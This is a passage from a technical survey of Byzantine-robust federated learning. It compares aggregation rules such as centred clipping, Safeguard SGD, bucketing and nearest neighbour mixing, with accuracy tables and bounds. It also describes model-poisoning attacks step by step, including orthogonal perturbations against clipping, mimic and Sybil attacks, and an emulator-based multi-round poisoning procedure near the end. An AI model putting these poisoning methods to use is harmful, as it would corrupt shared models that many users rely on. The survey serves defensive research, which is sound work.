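With τ = 1 the server does not clip these vectors. With τ = 0.1 it shortens their offsets but does not change their direction. Momentum also helps the attack by making the aggregate change slowly. The perpendicular direction then stays nearly the same from round to round, so the shifts accumulate. The biased output also becomes the next clipping centre, so each round starts from the error the attackers have already caused.

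Clipping can even help the attackers. Suppose that noise places honest vectors at a distance of about 10 from the centre, that τ = 1, and that 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine. The server shortens the honest offsets to a tenth of their length, so they correct any bias in the centre only a tenth as strongly, but it leaves the attackers' offsets of length 1 unchanged. The honest and Byzantine contributions balance only when the centre has drifted about 2.5 from the honest average.

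| Accuracy under relocated orthogonal perturbation | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 64.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

At β = 0.99 and τ = 1, the accuracy of centred clipping fell from 84.6% under the variance attack to 48.9% under this attack. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 59.0% to 19.2%. Without momentum, a single attacker among 25 workers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60.4%, compared with 87.0% under the variance attack. With β = 0.9, a single attacker did little harm, and accuracy was 85.4%. The attack assumes an omniscient attacker, but a version that used only the last aggregate as its target, and so needs no honest gradients, was also quite effective.

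The choice of clipping radius τ may explain part of the damage. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β because momentum reduces the spread among honest workers' vectors. Özfatura and colleagues used radii of 0.1 and 1 for every β. A radius of 1 was probably too large at β = 0.99, where 0.1 did better by 16 points. But a small radius can also hurt training. When the workers' data differed, centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.99 failed to train a good model even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues had found the rule stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but that test did not use momentum.

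Özfatura and colleagues proposed sequential centred clipping, which makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by how closely their vectors align with the last aggregate and divides them into clusters. It forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster, then clips each group's average in turn, moving the centre after each. With β = 0.9, accuracy under all the tested attacks came close to the level without attackers.

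The paper claims complete robustness against relocated orthogonal perturbation, but its attackers did not adapt to the new rule. The server still clips the first group around the last aggregate, which the attackers know. The paper also concedes that Byzantine workers can fall into several clusters, which puts more than one Byzantine worker in the same group.

### Excluding workers by their record

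In Safeguard SGD, from *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the server itself keeps a record for each worker and uses it to decide whom to exclude. In each round it does the following:

1. For every remaining worker, it adds up the gradients received since the start of the current window, scaled by the number of remaining workers.
2. It finds a worker whose sum lies within a threshold 𝒯 of the sums of more than half of all workers. This worker serves as the reference.
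3. It excludes every worker whose sum is more than 2𝒯 from the reference.
4. It averages the latest gradients of the remaining workers and updates the model.

The server runs this check over a short and a long window at the same time. In the theory, 𝒯 grows roughly with the square root of the window length, as summed honest noise does, so any two honest sums very probably lie within 𝒯 of each other. More than half of the workers are within 𝒯 of the reference, so at least one of them is honest. By the triangle inequality, every other honest worker is then within 2𝒯 of the reference, and the server keeps it. A worker that adds the same shift every round moves away from the reference in proportion to the number of rounds and eventually crosses the threshold. A Byzantine worker can avoid exclusion by keeping its total deviation small, but this also limits the harm it can do.

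The guarantee holds for any f < n/2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of rounds needed to bring the gradient's length down to ε is of order

(δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴,

compared with (δ + 1/n)/ε⁴ for worker momentum. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the brackets are 0.075 and 0.255. If the server also adds random noise to its updates and runs about d times as many rounds, the theorem guarantees that training does not stop at a saddle point.

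The better rate depends on a stronger assumption, that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even normally distributed noise. The Safeguard paper states that its results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are exponentially rare. This weaker condition covers normal noise, but not the heavy-tailed noise that Karimireddy and colleagues consider common in deep learning.

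The experiments used ResNet-20 with 10 workers, four of them Byzantine. The variance attack shifted values by 0.3 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, Safeguard SGD excluded all the attackers and reached about 92% accuracy, the same as training with only the honest workers. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached 21% to 22%. On CIFAR-100, Safeguard SGD reached 68%, while the other three rules reached less than 7%.

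The paper also tested attacks designed for this defence, in which Byzantine workers sent the true gradient reversed and multiplied by 0.6 or 0.7. At 0.6, the server excluded no workers, and accuracy fell to about 89% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. At 0.7, it caught some of the attackers, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was between 91% and 92%. The loss of about eight points on CIFAR-100 shows that attackers who stay just below the threshold can still do noticeable damage. A more thorough search might find a more damaging attack.

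Safeguard SGD is also harder to set up than a memoryless rule. In the experiments, an automatic procedure chose the thresholds from a trial run on a worker known to be honest, and such a worker may not be available in federated learning. Karimireddy and colleagues regard permanent exclusion as risky because the server cannot undo a mistake. A variant avoids this by readmitting all workers at regular intervals. It also tolerates some changes of identity, and it kept its accuracy under the variance attack when the server readmitted everyone every six passes through the data. But each reset gives the attackers another chance to do harm before the server excludes them again.

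### Proposals since 2025

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) has each worker apply momentum twice, by taking a running average of its running average of gradients. This also helps correct the errors introduced when workers compress their vectors to save bandwidth. When the weight on each new gradient is small, double momentum has about half the variance of single momentum, but it doubles the typical age of the gradients. Halving that weight in single momentum would have about the same effect on both.

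*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends worker momentum to Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and orthogonalises the momentum before each step. The server first combines the workers' momentum vectors with a robust rule. The usual robustness bounds limit the Euclidean distance to the honest workers' average, but Muon's progress depends on the error measured in the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the nuclear norm can be up to √1,000, or about 32, times the Euclidean length, so a Euclidean bound may become much weaker when converted to the nuclear norm.

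Worker momentum also requires each worker to take part in many rounds, which a phone that connects only occasionally cannot do. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore moves the momentum back to the server. Workers send ordinary gradients, and the server combines them with a robust rule such as Krum, then applies Nesterov's momentum, a variant that gives extra weight to the latest gradient. This also avoids having workers' running averages drift apart when their data differ. The paper reports faster convergence and higher accuracy than existing methods in most of its tests on two image datasets and one of short texts.

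When this method uses a robust rule like Krum, it is permutation-invariant, so the lower bound applies to it. Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids a contradiction by assuming that the aggregate always has a positive inner product with the true gradient. No permutation-invariant rule can satisfy this assumption in both the noisy and noiseless problems above. Between the two minima, the true gradients of the two problems have opposite signs, but the server receives the same values in both and has to move the parameter in the same direction.

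## Honest workers with different data

A robust rule can harm training even when every worker is honest. The server knows only an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers, so it trims or ignores vectors in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. If those vectors contain information that the others lack, the model never learns it.

### Failures without attackers

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy and colleagues gave three examples in which all workers draw their data from one distribution and none is Byzantine.

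Suppose an odd number of workers each send 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median, Krum and Bulyan can only return 1 or −1. If 26 of 51 workers send 1 and 25 send −1, their mean is 0.02 and their median is 1. Training might still work, because the sign of the error changes at random between rounds and much of the error cancels.

In the second example, the honest values have the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, so most are small and a few are very large. Their mean is 1.5, but their median is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, because the median does not depend on how large the large values are. The error has the same sign in every round, so it does not cancel. Adding workers does not reduce it, but larger mini-batches do, because they reduce the skew.

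The third example uses real images from MNIST, with half of the training data from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. Gradients from images of the same class resemble each other, and in most rounds the two most common classes supply most of the gradients. The median, the geometric median and Krum produced updates close to these majority gradients, and the model learned only two of the ten classes.

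Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that ordinary SGD converges on some simple convex problems where these three rules do not, however many workers take part. They still consider the rules adequate for standard image recognition with large mini-batches, where the noise is nearly normal.

Larger mini-batches stop helping when the workers hold different data. Suppose the same 26 workers send 1 in every round and the same 25 send −1. The median is then always 1, and its error adds up over the rounds instead of cancelling. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested this on an imbalanced version of MNIST with 20 honest workers. When all workers had the same mix of digits, Krum, the geometric median and the median reached about 98% to 99% accuracy, close to plain averaging. When the mix differed, Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric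 median to 82.6% and the median to 80.4%, while averaging stayed at 98.8%.

According to the paper, the models with these lower figures learned only the two or three most common digits. Such a model would score about 30% at most on a balanced test set, so the test images must have been imbalanced too. The overall accuracy therefore reflects little of the harm to the rare digits.

### Whose data the server ignores

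Suppose that all 51 workers are honest and that 12 of them send 1 while the other 39 send 0. The average is 0.24. A server that has to tolerate 12 Byzantine workers must still return 0, because the 39 zeros could be the complete honest group, as in the proof of the limit on the robustness coefficient κ. The server therefore has to ignore the 12 honest workers that sent 1.

If the model is for a phone keyboard, those 12 might be people who write in a less common language. Their data stays unusual, so the server ignores their updates throughout training. The model then works worst for them, even though its average accuracy may be high.

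Attackers can aggravate this without inventing any vectors. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in the bucketing paper, all Byzantine workers copy the same honest worker in every round, which multiplies its influence. The server might detect the identical vectors but could not identify the original, and small random changes would disguise the copies. With 5 of 25 workers Byzantine and each honest worker holding only a few digits, the attack reduced accuracy to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, while averaging still reached 92.7%. When all workers had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% with every rule, because copying a typical worker does little harm.

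### An error that more training cannot remove

When datasets differ, each honest worker i has its own cost function Qᵢ. The server's goal is to minimise their average over the honest workers, Q_H. Allouah and colleagues measure how much the workers differ by a number G² that satisfies, at every x,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Qᵢ(x) − ∇Q_H(x)‖² ≤ G², with the sum over the honest workers.

The left side is the variance of the honest workers' gradients when each worker uses all its data, which removes sampling noise. Suppose each honest worker in the running example has the cost (x − aᵢ)²/2, where the aᵢ are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The gradients are x − aᵢ, and their variance is 0.0536 at every x. Neither larger mini-batches nor momentum can reduce this variance.

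Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a final value of ‖∇Q_H‖² below the order of (f/n)G². A one-parameter example shows where this limit comes from. Let n − f workers compute gradients of x²/2 and the other f compute gradients of (x − a)²/2.

If the f unusual workers are Byzantine, the honest minimum is at 0. If they are honest, and f of the ordinary-looking workers are Byzantine, the honest minimum is at fa/(n − f). The server receives the same vectors in both cases. Whatever x it chooses, in one case it is at least half the distance between the two minima away from the correct one. Dividing the square of that distance by the G² of the second case gives

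‖∇Q_H(x)‖² ≥ [ f / (4(n − 2f)) ] · G².

For 51 workers with 12 Byzantine, this is 0.11 · G², so the remaining gradient can be a third as long as G.

Keeping a record of each worker's past vectors helps against attacks hidden in sampling noise, but it does not help here. Each worker's vectors are consistent with one fixed dataset throughout training, so further rounds do not help the server tell whether that dataset is real.

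Allouah and colleagues prove an upper bound of a similar form. In their algorithm the workers send exact gradients, the server aggregates them with an (f, κ)-robust rule, and after T rounds it keeps the parameters x̂ at which the aggregate was shortest. Then

‖∇Q_H(x̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (Q_H(x₀) − Q*)/T.

Here L limits how quickly the workers' gradients can change, x₀ is the starting point and Q* is the lowest possible value of Q_H. The second term vanishes as T grows, but the first remains because the aggregate may be wrong by up to √κ · G in every round. The server therefore cannot reliably follow a gradient shorter than that. With mini-batches and worker momentum, the corresponding bound is 36κG² plus terms that vanish, and it holds only on average over the random samples.

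With the trimmed mean's exact coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the constant term 4κG² is 16 times the limit in the example. The gap can be much larger for rules whose κ does not shrink with f. With one Byzantine worker among 51, the constant term is 0.08G² for the trimmed mean but 4G² for the median.

The limit disappears if the honest workers come to agree during training. Karimireddy and colleagues replace G² by B²‖∇Q_H(x)‖², which forces all honest gradients to vanish at the same point. A model with enough parameters to fit everyone's data can satisfy this, which they consider realistic for modern networks. Their theorem then guarantees convergence to a zero gradient, but only if B² is below 1/(60cf/n), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 12 of 51 workers Byzantine, B² must be below 0.071. If ten equal groups of workers each held one digit, and their gradients were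 equally long and perpendicular, B² would be 9. A network that can fit all the data may therefore still be far from meeting this condition during training.

### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the vectors more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In each round the server does the following:

1. It shuffles the n vectors at random.
2. It divides them into groups, or buckets, of at most s vectors and averages each group.
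3. It applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to the averages.

Chen and colleagues had earlier combined group averages with the geometric median to reduce sampling noise. Here the groups also mix different kinds of data, and the shuffle gives every honest worker the same chance of influencing the result. The expected squared distance between the averages of two groups without Byzantine workers is s times smaller than between two individual honest workers. However, one Byzantine worker can corrupt a whole group, so the share of corrupted inputs can grow by a factor of s. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and groups of s = 2, up to 12 of the 26 averages may be corrupt.

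Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable s, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median is of order (f/n)ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The error goes to zero as the Byzantine share f/n does. Their bound for the median has an extra factor of d, which they suspect comes from how they measure variance. For Krum, the theorem requires the corrupted share to stay below a quarter after grouping, so it does not cover any grouping when 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine.

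The table gives accuracies on MNIST when the workers hold different data, with and without groups of two.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
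| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helps all three of the older rules, though Krum remains poor under the mimic attack. Centred clipping does almost as well without it. This may be because the clipping radius was 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum setting. If few honest vectors lie farther than that from the centre, the rule is almost a plain average, which does well on both tests. This explanation also fits the rule's failure on uneven data at the much smaller radius that Özfatura and colleagues used.

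Random grouping also weakens the guarantee for any single round. Suppose four honest workers send −1, −1, 1 and 1. If each −1 is paired with a 1, both averages are 0. But with probability one third, the shuffle pairs equal values and the averages are −1 and 1. The honest inputs then differ as much as before, while the Byzantine share may have doubled. Allouah and colleagues object that exact gradients would not remove this risk, because it comes from the shuffle, not the data.

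### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed a replacement without random groups, called nearest neighbour mixing:

1. For each vector, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

With the 26 workers who send 1 and the 25 who send −1, a server that has to tolerate one Byzantine worker replaces each 1 with the average of 26 ones and 24 minus ones, which is 0.04, and each −1 with 0. The median is now 0.04 instead of 1, close to the true average of 0.02. If the server has to tolerate 12 Byzantine workers, it averages only 39 neighbours and the median is 0.33, which is still a large improvement.

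Mixing works because the neighbourhoods overlap. With f = 12, each neighbourhood contains 39 of the 51 vectors, so any two share at least 27, and their averages cannot differ as much as the original vectors do. A Byzantine vector can enter an honest worker's neighbourhood only if it is at least as close to that worker's vector as some honest vector it displaces.

If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing first gives a combination with a coefficient of at most

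[ 8f / (n − f) ] · (κ + 1).

For any rule with a bounded κ, this is of order f/n, so the remaining training error matches the lower bound up to a constant. The guarantee holds in every round without averaging over shuffles. Mixing takes O(n²d) time, the same order as Krum.

The constant of 8 matters when there are many attackers. With one Byzantine worker among 51, the formula reduces the median's coefficient from 1 to 0.32. With 12, it gives 6.9, compared with 1.8 for the median alone. The formula can improve on κ only if n is greater than 9f, so it does not explain the gains in the following experiment, where 4 of 17 workers were Byzantine.

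In that experiment, each worker had a very different mix of MNIST digits, and the model reached 98.0% accuracy without attackers. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks, two of which Allouah and colleagues optimised for strength. For each attack, Allouah and colleagues used the highest accuracy reached during training, so the table doesn't show any later declines.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbour mixing |
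|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, but not its best result under every attack. Under "A Little Is Enough", the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Mixing improved the trimmed mean's worst case by more than 50 points, even though the rule's κ was already the lowest possible. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing average rather than worst cases might explain this improvement.

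On CIFAR-10, 2 of 17 workers were Byzantine and the data differed moderately across workers. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, bucketing with either the median or the geometric median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while mixing did much better. All the methods trained successfully when the attackers only used wrong labels.

Neither repair would help the 12 honest workers who send 1 while 39 others send 0. Mixing with f = 12 leaves the 39 zeros unchanged, so the median is 0. With groups of two, at least 14 of the 26 averages are 0, so the median is again 0. These methods restore the influence of honest groups with more than f workers, the assumed number of attackers, but a group of f or fewer can still lose all its influence.

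### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argue that giving all the remaining workers equal weight is itself a mistake. Once the server has excluded some workers, the labels held by the rest may be unbalanced. Their method, FedLAW, therefore learns one weight wᵢ per worker along with the model, by minimising

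w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + … + wₙQₙ(x).

The weights must add up to 1, none may be negative or exceed a cap, and only a fixed number may be above zero. If that number is n − f and the cap is 1/(n − f), the server has to exclude exactly f workers and weight the others equally. A higher cap lets the weights differ. Each update takes two exchanges of messages:

1. The workers send their gradients, and the server makes a trial step with the current weights.
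2. The workers evaluate the trial model and return their losses and new gradients.
3. The server lowers each worker's weight in proportion to its reported loss, and raises it if the worker's first gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new ones.
4. It keeps the largest weights, adjusts them to meet the constraints, and repeats the step from the original model with the new weights.

The experiments used 200 workers, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with moderately different data across workers and 40% of workers using wrong labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, while the best competitor, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. With more uneven data and reversed gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best competitor. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, it performed about as well as the strongest competitor. Parsa and colleagues say that faster convergence largely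 makes up for the second exchange of messages.

These comparisons leave out nearest neighbour mixing. With 200 workers, Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 49 Byzantine ones, but these tests had 80. All five attacks were general, and none was designed to manipulate learned weights.

The theory is weaker than the experiments suggest. It assumes that no Byzantine vector is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server would approximate by clipping. The bound on the squared bias for one round includes a term equal to 4f times the heterogeneity of the honest gradients, which is 320 times the heterogeneity when f = 80. The trimmed mean's κ for the same numbers is 2.

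The objective also favours workers with low losses, who may not have the data the model lacks. An honest worker with rare or difficult examples may report a high loss and receive less weight, while an attacker can report a loss of zero. A separate theorem covers false losses, but the direct limit on how much the server can favour any worker is the cap on each weight.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

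All these methods require the server to compare individual updates. Federated systems often hide those updates, because an attacker who has a worker's gradient may be able to reconstruct some of the worker's training data. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes the usual protection, in which workers add random masks that cancel in the total. For example, one worker adds 5 to its value of 0.7 and another subtracts 5 from its value of 0.9. The server receives 5.7 and −4.1 and can't work out either original value, but the sum is still 1.6. Gilbert points out that this privacy depends on the server following the protocol, since a dishonest server could invent participants.

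One Byzantine worker can control a sum of the workers' gradients, and a server that sees only the sum cannot find a median, trim extreme values or measure distances between gradients.

In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation. Each worker could clip its own offset from the public centre, and the server would add up the results. But a Byzantine worker would not clip its offset, so the system would also need a way to check vectors that the server cannot see.

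Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compare several earlier attempts to have both properties. Two of them, BREA and ByzSecAgg, run Multi-Krum on hidden gradients but reveal the distances between them to the server, and their privacy rests on mathematical problems that are assumed to be hard. Another, ByITFL, avoids that assumption but needs a public dataset at the server. Egger and Bitar's own protocol combines nearest neighbour mixing with Krum or Multi-Krum:

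1. Each worker splits its gradient into random-looking shares and sends one to every other worker. Up to z colluding workers learn nothing from their shares.
2. The workers use the shares to compute pieces of the distance between every two gradients. The server assembles the distances and finds each worker's nearest neighbours.
3. The server asks the workers for the sum over each neighbourhood, in a way that hides from them which gradients it wants. The workers add a shared random vector that hides the sum from the server.
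4. The server sends the masked sums back as new shares. The workers remove the mask and compute pieces of the distances between the sums.
5. The server applies Krum to those distances and recovers only the selected result.

The protocol works if n is greater than both 3f and 2(z + f). With 51 workers and f = 12, it can withstand up to 13 colluding workers. The server still learns all the distances between gradients and between neighbourhood sums, and the privacy proof assumes that the server does not collude with any worker.

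The main drawback is the amount of communication. With n workers and d parameters, each worker's traffic is of order dn², compared with dn for BREA and d for ordinary training. For 51 workers and a million parameters, dn² is about 2.6 billion numbers per round. To reduce this, Egger and Bitar let each worker test how its loss changes along a few random directions and send one number per direction instead of a full gradient. In their MNIST experiment, this replaced 7,840 numbers with 64.

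That experiment trained a logistic regression with 40 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, on very uneven data. The table gives the highest accuracies with full gradients. Multi-Krum without mixing represents BREA and ByzSecAgg.

| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Inner product manipulation | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
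| Reversed gradients | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Mixing added 0.8 to 14.5 points compared with the earlier private schemes. Egger and Bitar also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using 15 workers, three of them Byzantine. Each worker sent five numbers per step instead of a full gradient, and accuracy matched that of a non-private method. Adding mixing to Multi-Krum made less difference for this kind of fine-tuning than it had on MNIST.

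## How many workers an attacker controls

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume at most f Byzantine workers, and the operator has to choose f before training starts. The operator can't determine the right value from the received vectors and may set f too low or too high, which have different consequences.

### Choosing the wrong f

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses both mistakes. Let b be the actual number of Byzantine workers and f the number the server assumes.

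If b is larger than f, a rule that is robust for f, such as the trimmed mean, may have no finite robustness coefficient. On the seven workers with two attackers at −10, a server that assumes f = 1 drops one −10 and the 1.4, then averages the rest to get −1.26. If the attackers sent −10 million, the output would be about −2 million. Chen and colleagues also prove that training can diverge when b exceeds f, whatever constant step length the server uses. Their theorems show that some rules fail in this way, but not that every rule does. The median and the geometric median do not use f, so their guarantees cover any b below n/2.

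If b is at most f, the guarantee holds but the server loses accuracy. No rule that is robust for f can have a coefficient below

f / (n − b − f).

The proof reuses the inputs from the earlier proof for b = f, in which f workers send 1, the other n − f send 0 and the server must return 0. If only b of the workers are Byzantine and all of them sent 0, the honest average is f/(n − b). Dividing its square by the honest variance gives the bound. For 51 workers it takes these values:

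| Assumed f | b = 0 | b = 5 | b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.12 | no guarantee |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.79 |

With 12 attackers, the limit on the squared error is four times as high if the server assumes 25 attackers as it is if the server assumes 12. The median of 51 values is the trimmed mean with f = 25, so a server that uses the median never underestimates f, but its error limit is always the one in the last row.

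Krum with nearest neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the limit, so the formula is correct up to a constant factor. The same formula applies when workers train on different datasets with heterogeneity G², where the squared gradient that remains after long training can be as large as f/(n − b − f) times G².

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. Byzantine workers sent random noise.

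| Assumed f | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | 4 attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 points. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the workers had similar data and by 11 when their data differed greatly. An operator whose workers have similar data should therefore err on the high side. When the data differed greatly, assuming seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 22 points, so a high estimate is riskier there. Random noise is a crude attack, so a more careful attacker would probably reduce the accuracies in the rows with f of 4 or more.

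Often no single value of f is correct for all of training. In large federated systems, the server samples a small number of workers each round, and the number of attackers in the sample varies. If 20% of all workers are Byzantine and the server samples 50, the sample contains 10 attackers on average, but more than 10 in about 42% of rounds. Setting f = 15 still leaves 3% of rounds unprotected because they contain more than 15 attackers. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out that the attackers' share and tactics can also change during training. They have the server switch between defences, but they also present a new attack that remains effective against this approach.

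### One attacker, many workers

The theorems require only that the assumed count of attacker-controlled workers be correct, regardless of how the attacker gained control of them. But the reasons for expecting a small count usually depend on each worker being a separate target. If an attacker compromised each of 51 workers independently with probability 1%, it would control more than 12 in about three of every 10¹⁵ training runs. If all 51 ran the same flawed program and the attacker exploited the flaw with probability 1%, each worker's risk would still be 1%, but the attacker would control all 51 workers in one of every hundred runs.

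In a Sybil attack, one participant registers under many identities. With 39 honest workers, an attacker needs 39 registrations to reach the one-half limit. Far fewer can do harm when the server has no defence. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an experiment in which two Sybils with wrongly labelled data made a model classify the digit 1 as 7. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), one malicious client creates the extra identities and uses artificial data to avoid the overhead of sharing real data among them.

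Shared software gives an attacker another way to gain many workers at once. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) mentions that an attacker could take over a popular app, or a software library that many apps include, and use unpatched security holes to stay on the devices.

They also consider poisoned data that reaches many workers. Suppose that 50 banks train a model together and 50 dishonest customers each give false data to a different bank. Every bank's gradient is then partly wrong, so all 50 workers would strictly count as Byzantine and no theorem would apply, even though honest customers greatly outnumber the dishonest one at each bank. In the paper's experiments, spreading poisoned data across organisations in this way did not affect accuracy, even with plain averaging, so counting Byzantine workers can overstate the danger as well as understate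 it.

### The dispute over realistic shares

In most of the attacks in earlier sections, the attacker controlled about 20% or more of the workers. *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that nobody could obtain such a share of a large deployed system. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would control 250 million phones.

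The paper distinguishes attackers who replace the vector a device sends from those who change only the data on it. The first kind of attacker has to break into the device. They could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, or rent or build a network of infected devices. They would also have to avoid malware scanners and Android's checks for modified devices, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Such a team could earn more from stolen passwords or ransomware. An insider at the company might control more than 10% of the devices, but would probably control the server too, which the usual threat model excludes.

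From published surveys and discussions among specialists, Shejwalkar and colleagues derive the following ranges for systems that run on personal devices:

| | Earlier papers | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| Total workers | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Workers used per round | all | a small fraction |
| Byzantine share, attacker controls the vectors | 20% to 50% | up to 0.01% |
| Byzantine share, attacker controls only data | – | up to 0.1% |

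For Gboard, controlling 0.01% of devices would take 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Controlling 25% would cost more than $6 billion. These ranges are expert judgements, not measurements of real attacks, and they assume that the operator already prevents Sybil attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

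One set of simulations tested existing attacks and a stronger new one, in which the attackers train the model to make its predictions worse and then scale their update to pass the server's rule. The simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 workers, and the server sampled 25 to 50 of them per round. Within the realistic ranges, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point when the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding. Norm-bounding shortens every vector longer than a set limit and then averages all the vectors. It takes O(nd) time, whereas Multi-Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 workers.

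Even with 1% of workers compromised, most losses were below one point. A sample of 50 workers then contains 0.5 attackers on average, so a round usually had no malicious vectors and rarely had more than one or two. The results are therefore compatible with the severe damage in earlier sections, where attackers sent a fifth of the vectors in every round. With 10% of workers compromised, the attacks did noticeable damage to the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, more than to norm-bounding.

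The paper's claim that plain averaging is also highly robust is harder to accept. With 0.01% of workers compromised, it reports an accuracy loss on FEMNIST of about 2 points in the results section but 10 points in the introduction. Both figures use the highest accuracy reached at any time during training, which may have come before the first attack. The attackers sent vectors scaled by a factor as large as 10²⁰, and the paper notes that one such vector prevents any further learning. With 50 workers per round for 500 rounds, the server makes 25,000 selections and has about a 92% chance of selecting a compromised worker at least once. An operator could restore a model saved before the attack, but the training run would still have failed.

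All these results concern attacks that lower overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, so their conclusion that simple defences suffice does not cover backdoors.

Later papers mostly challenge the assumption that operators can keep out fake workers. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that one laptop can imitate many phones with free Android emulators. Their attacker sees only the models that the server sends out. It knows neither the honest vectors nor the aggregation rule, and proceeds as follows:

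1. Before training, it chooses at random whether to push each parameter up or down, and keeps these directions throughout.
2. In each round, all the fake workers push in those directions, using sizes that the attacker estimates from recent changes in the model.
3. If a statistical test shows that the model is not moving as intended, the attacker assumes that the server is rejecting its vectors and makes them smaller.

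Keeping the directions fixed prevents the pushes from cancelling between rounds. In a test against the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' earlier attack reversed direction in more than 40% of the parameters between consecutive rounds late in training, and the model recovered. Xie and colleagues report that their attack broke eight defences and often reduced the model to guessing. They also designed a detector for workers with unchanging directions, but the attacker could evade it by reversing a few directions at random in each round. Their initial tests had one fake worker for every five genuine ones, so their results do not contradict those for shares below 0.1%.

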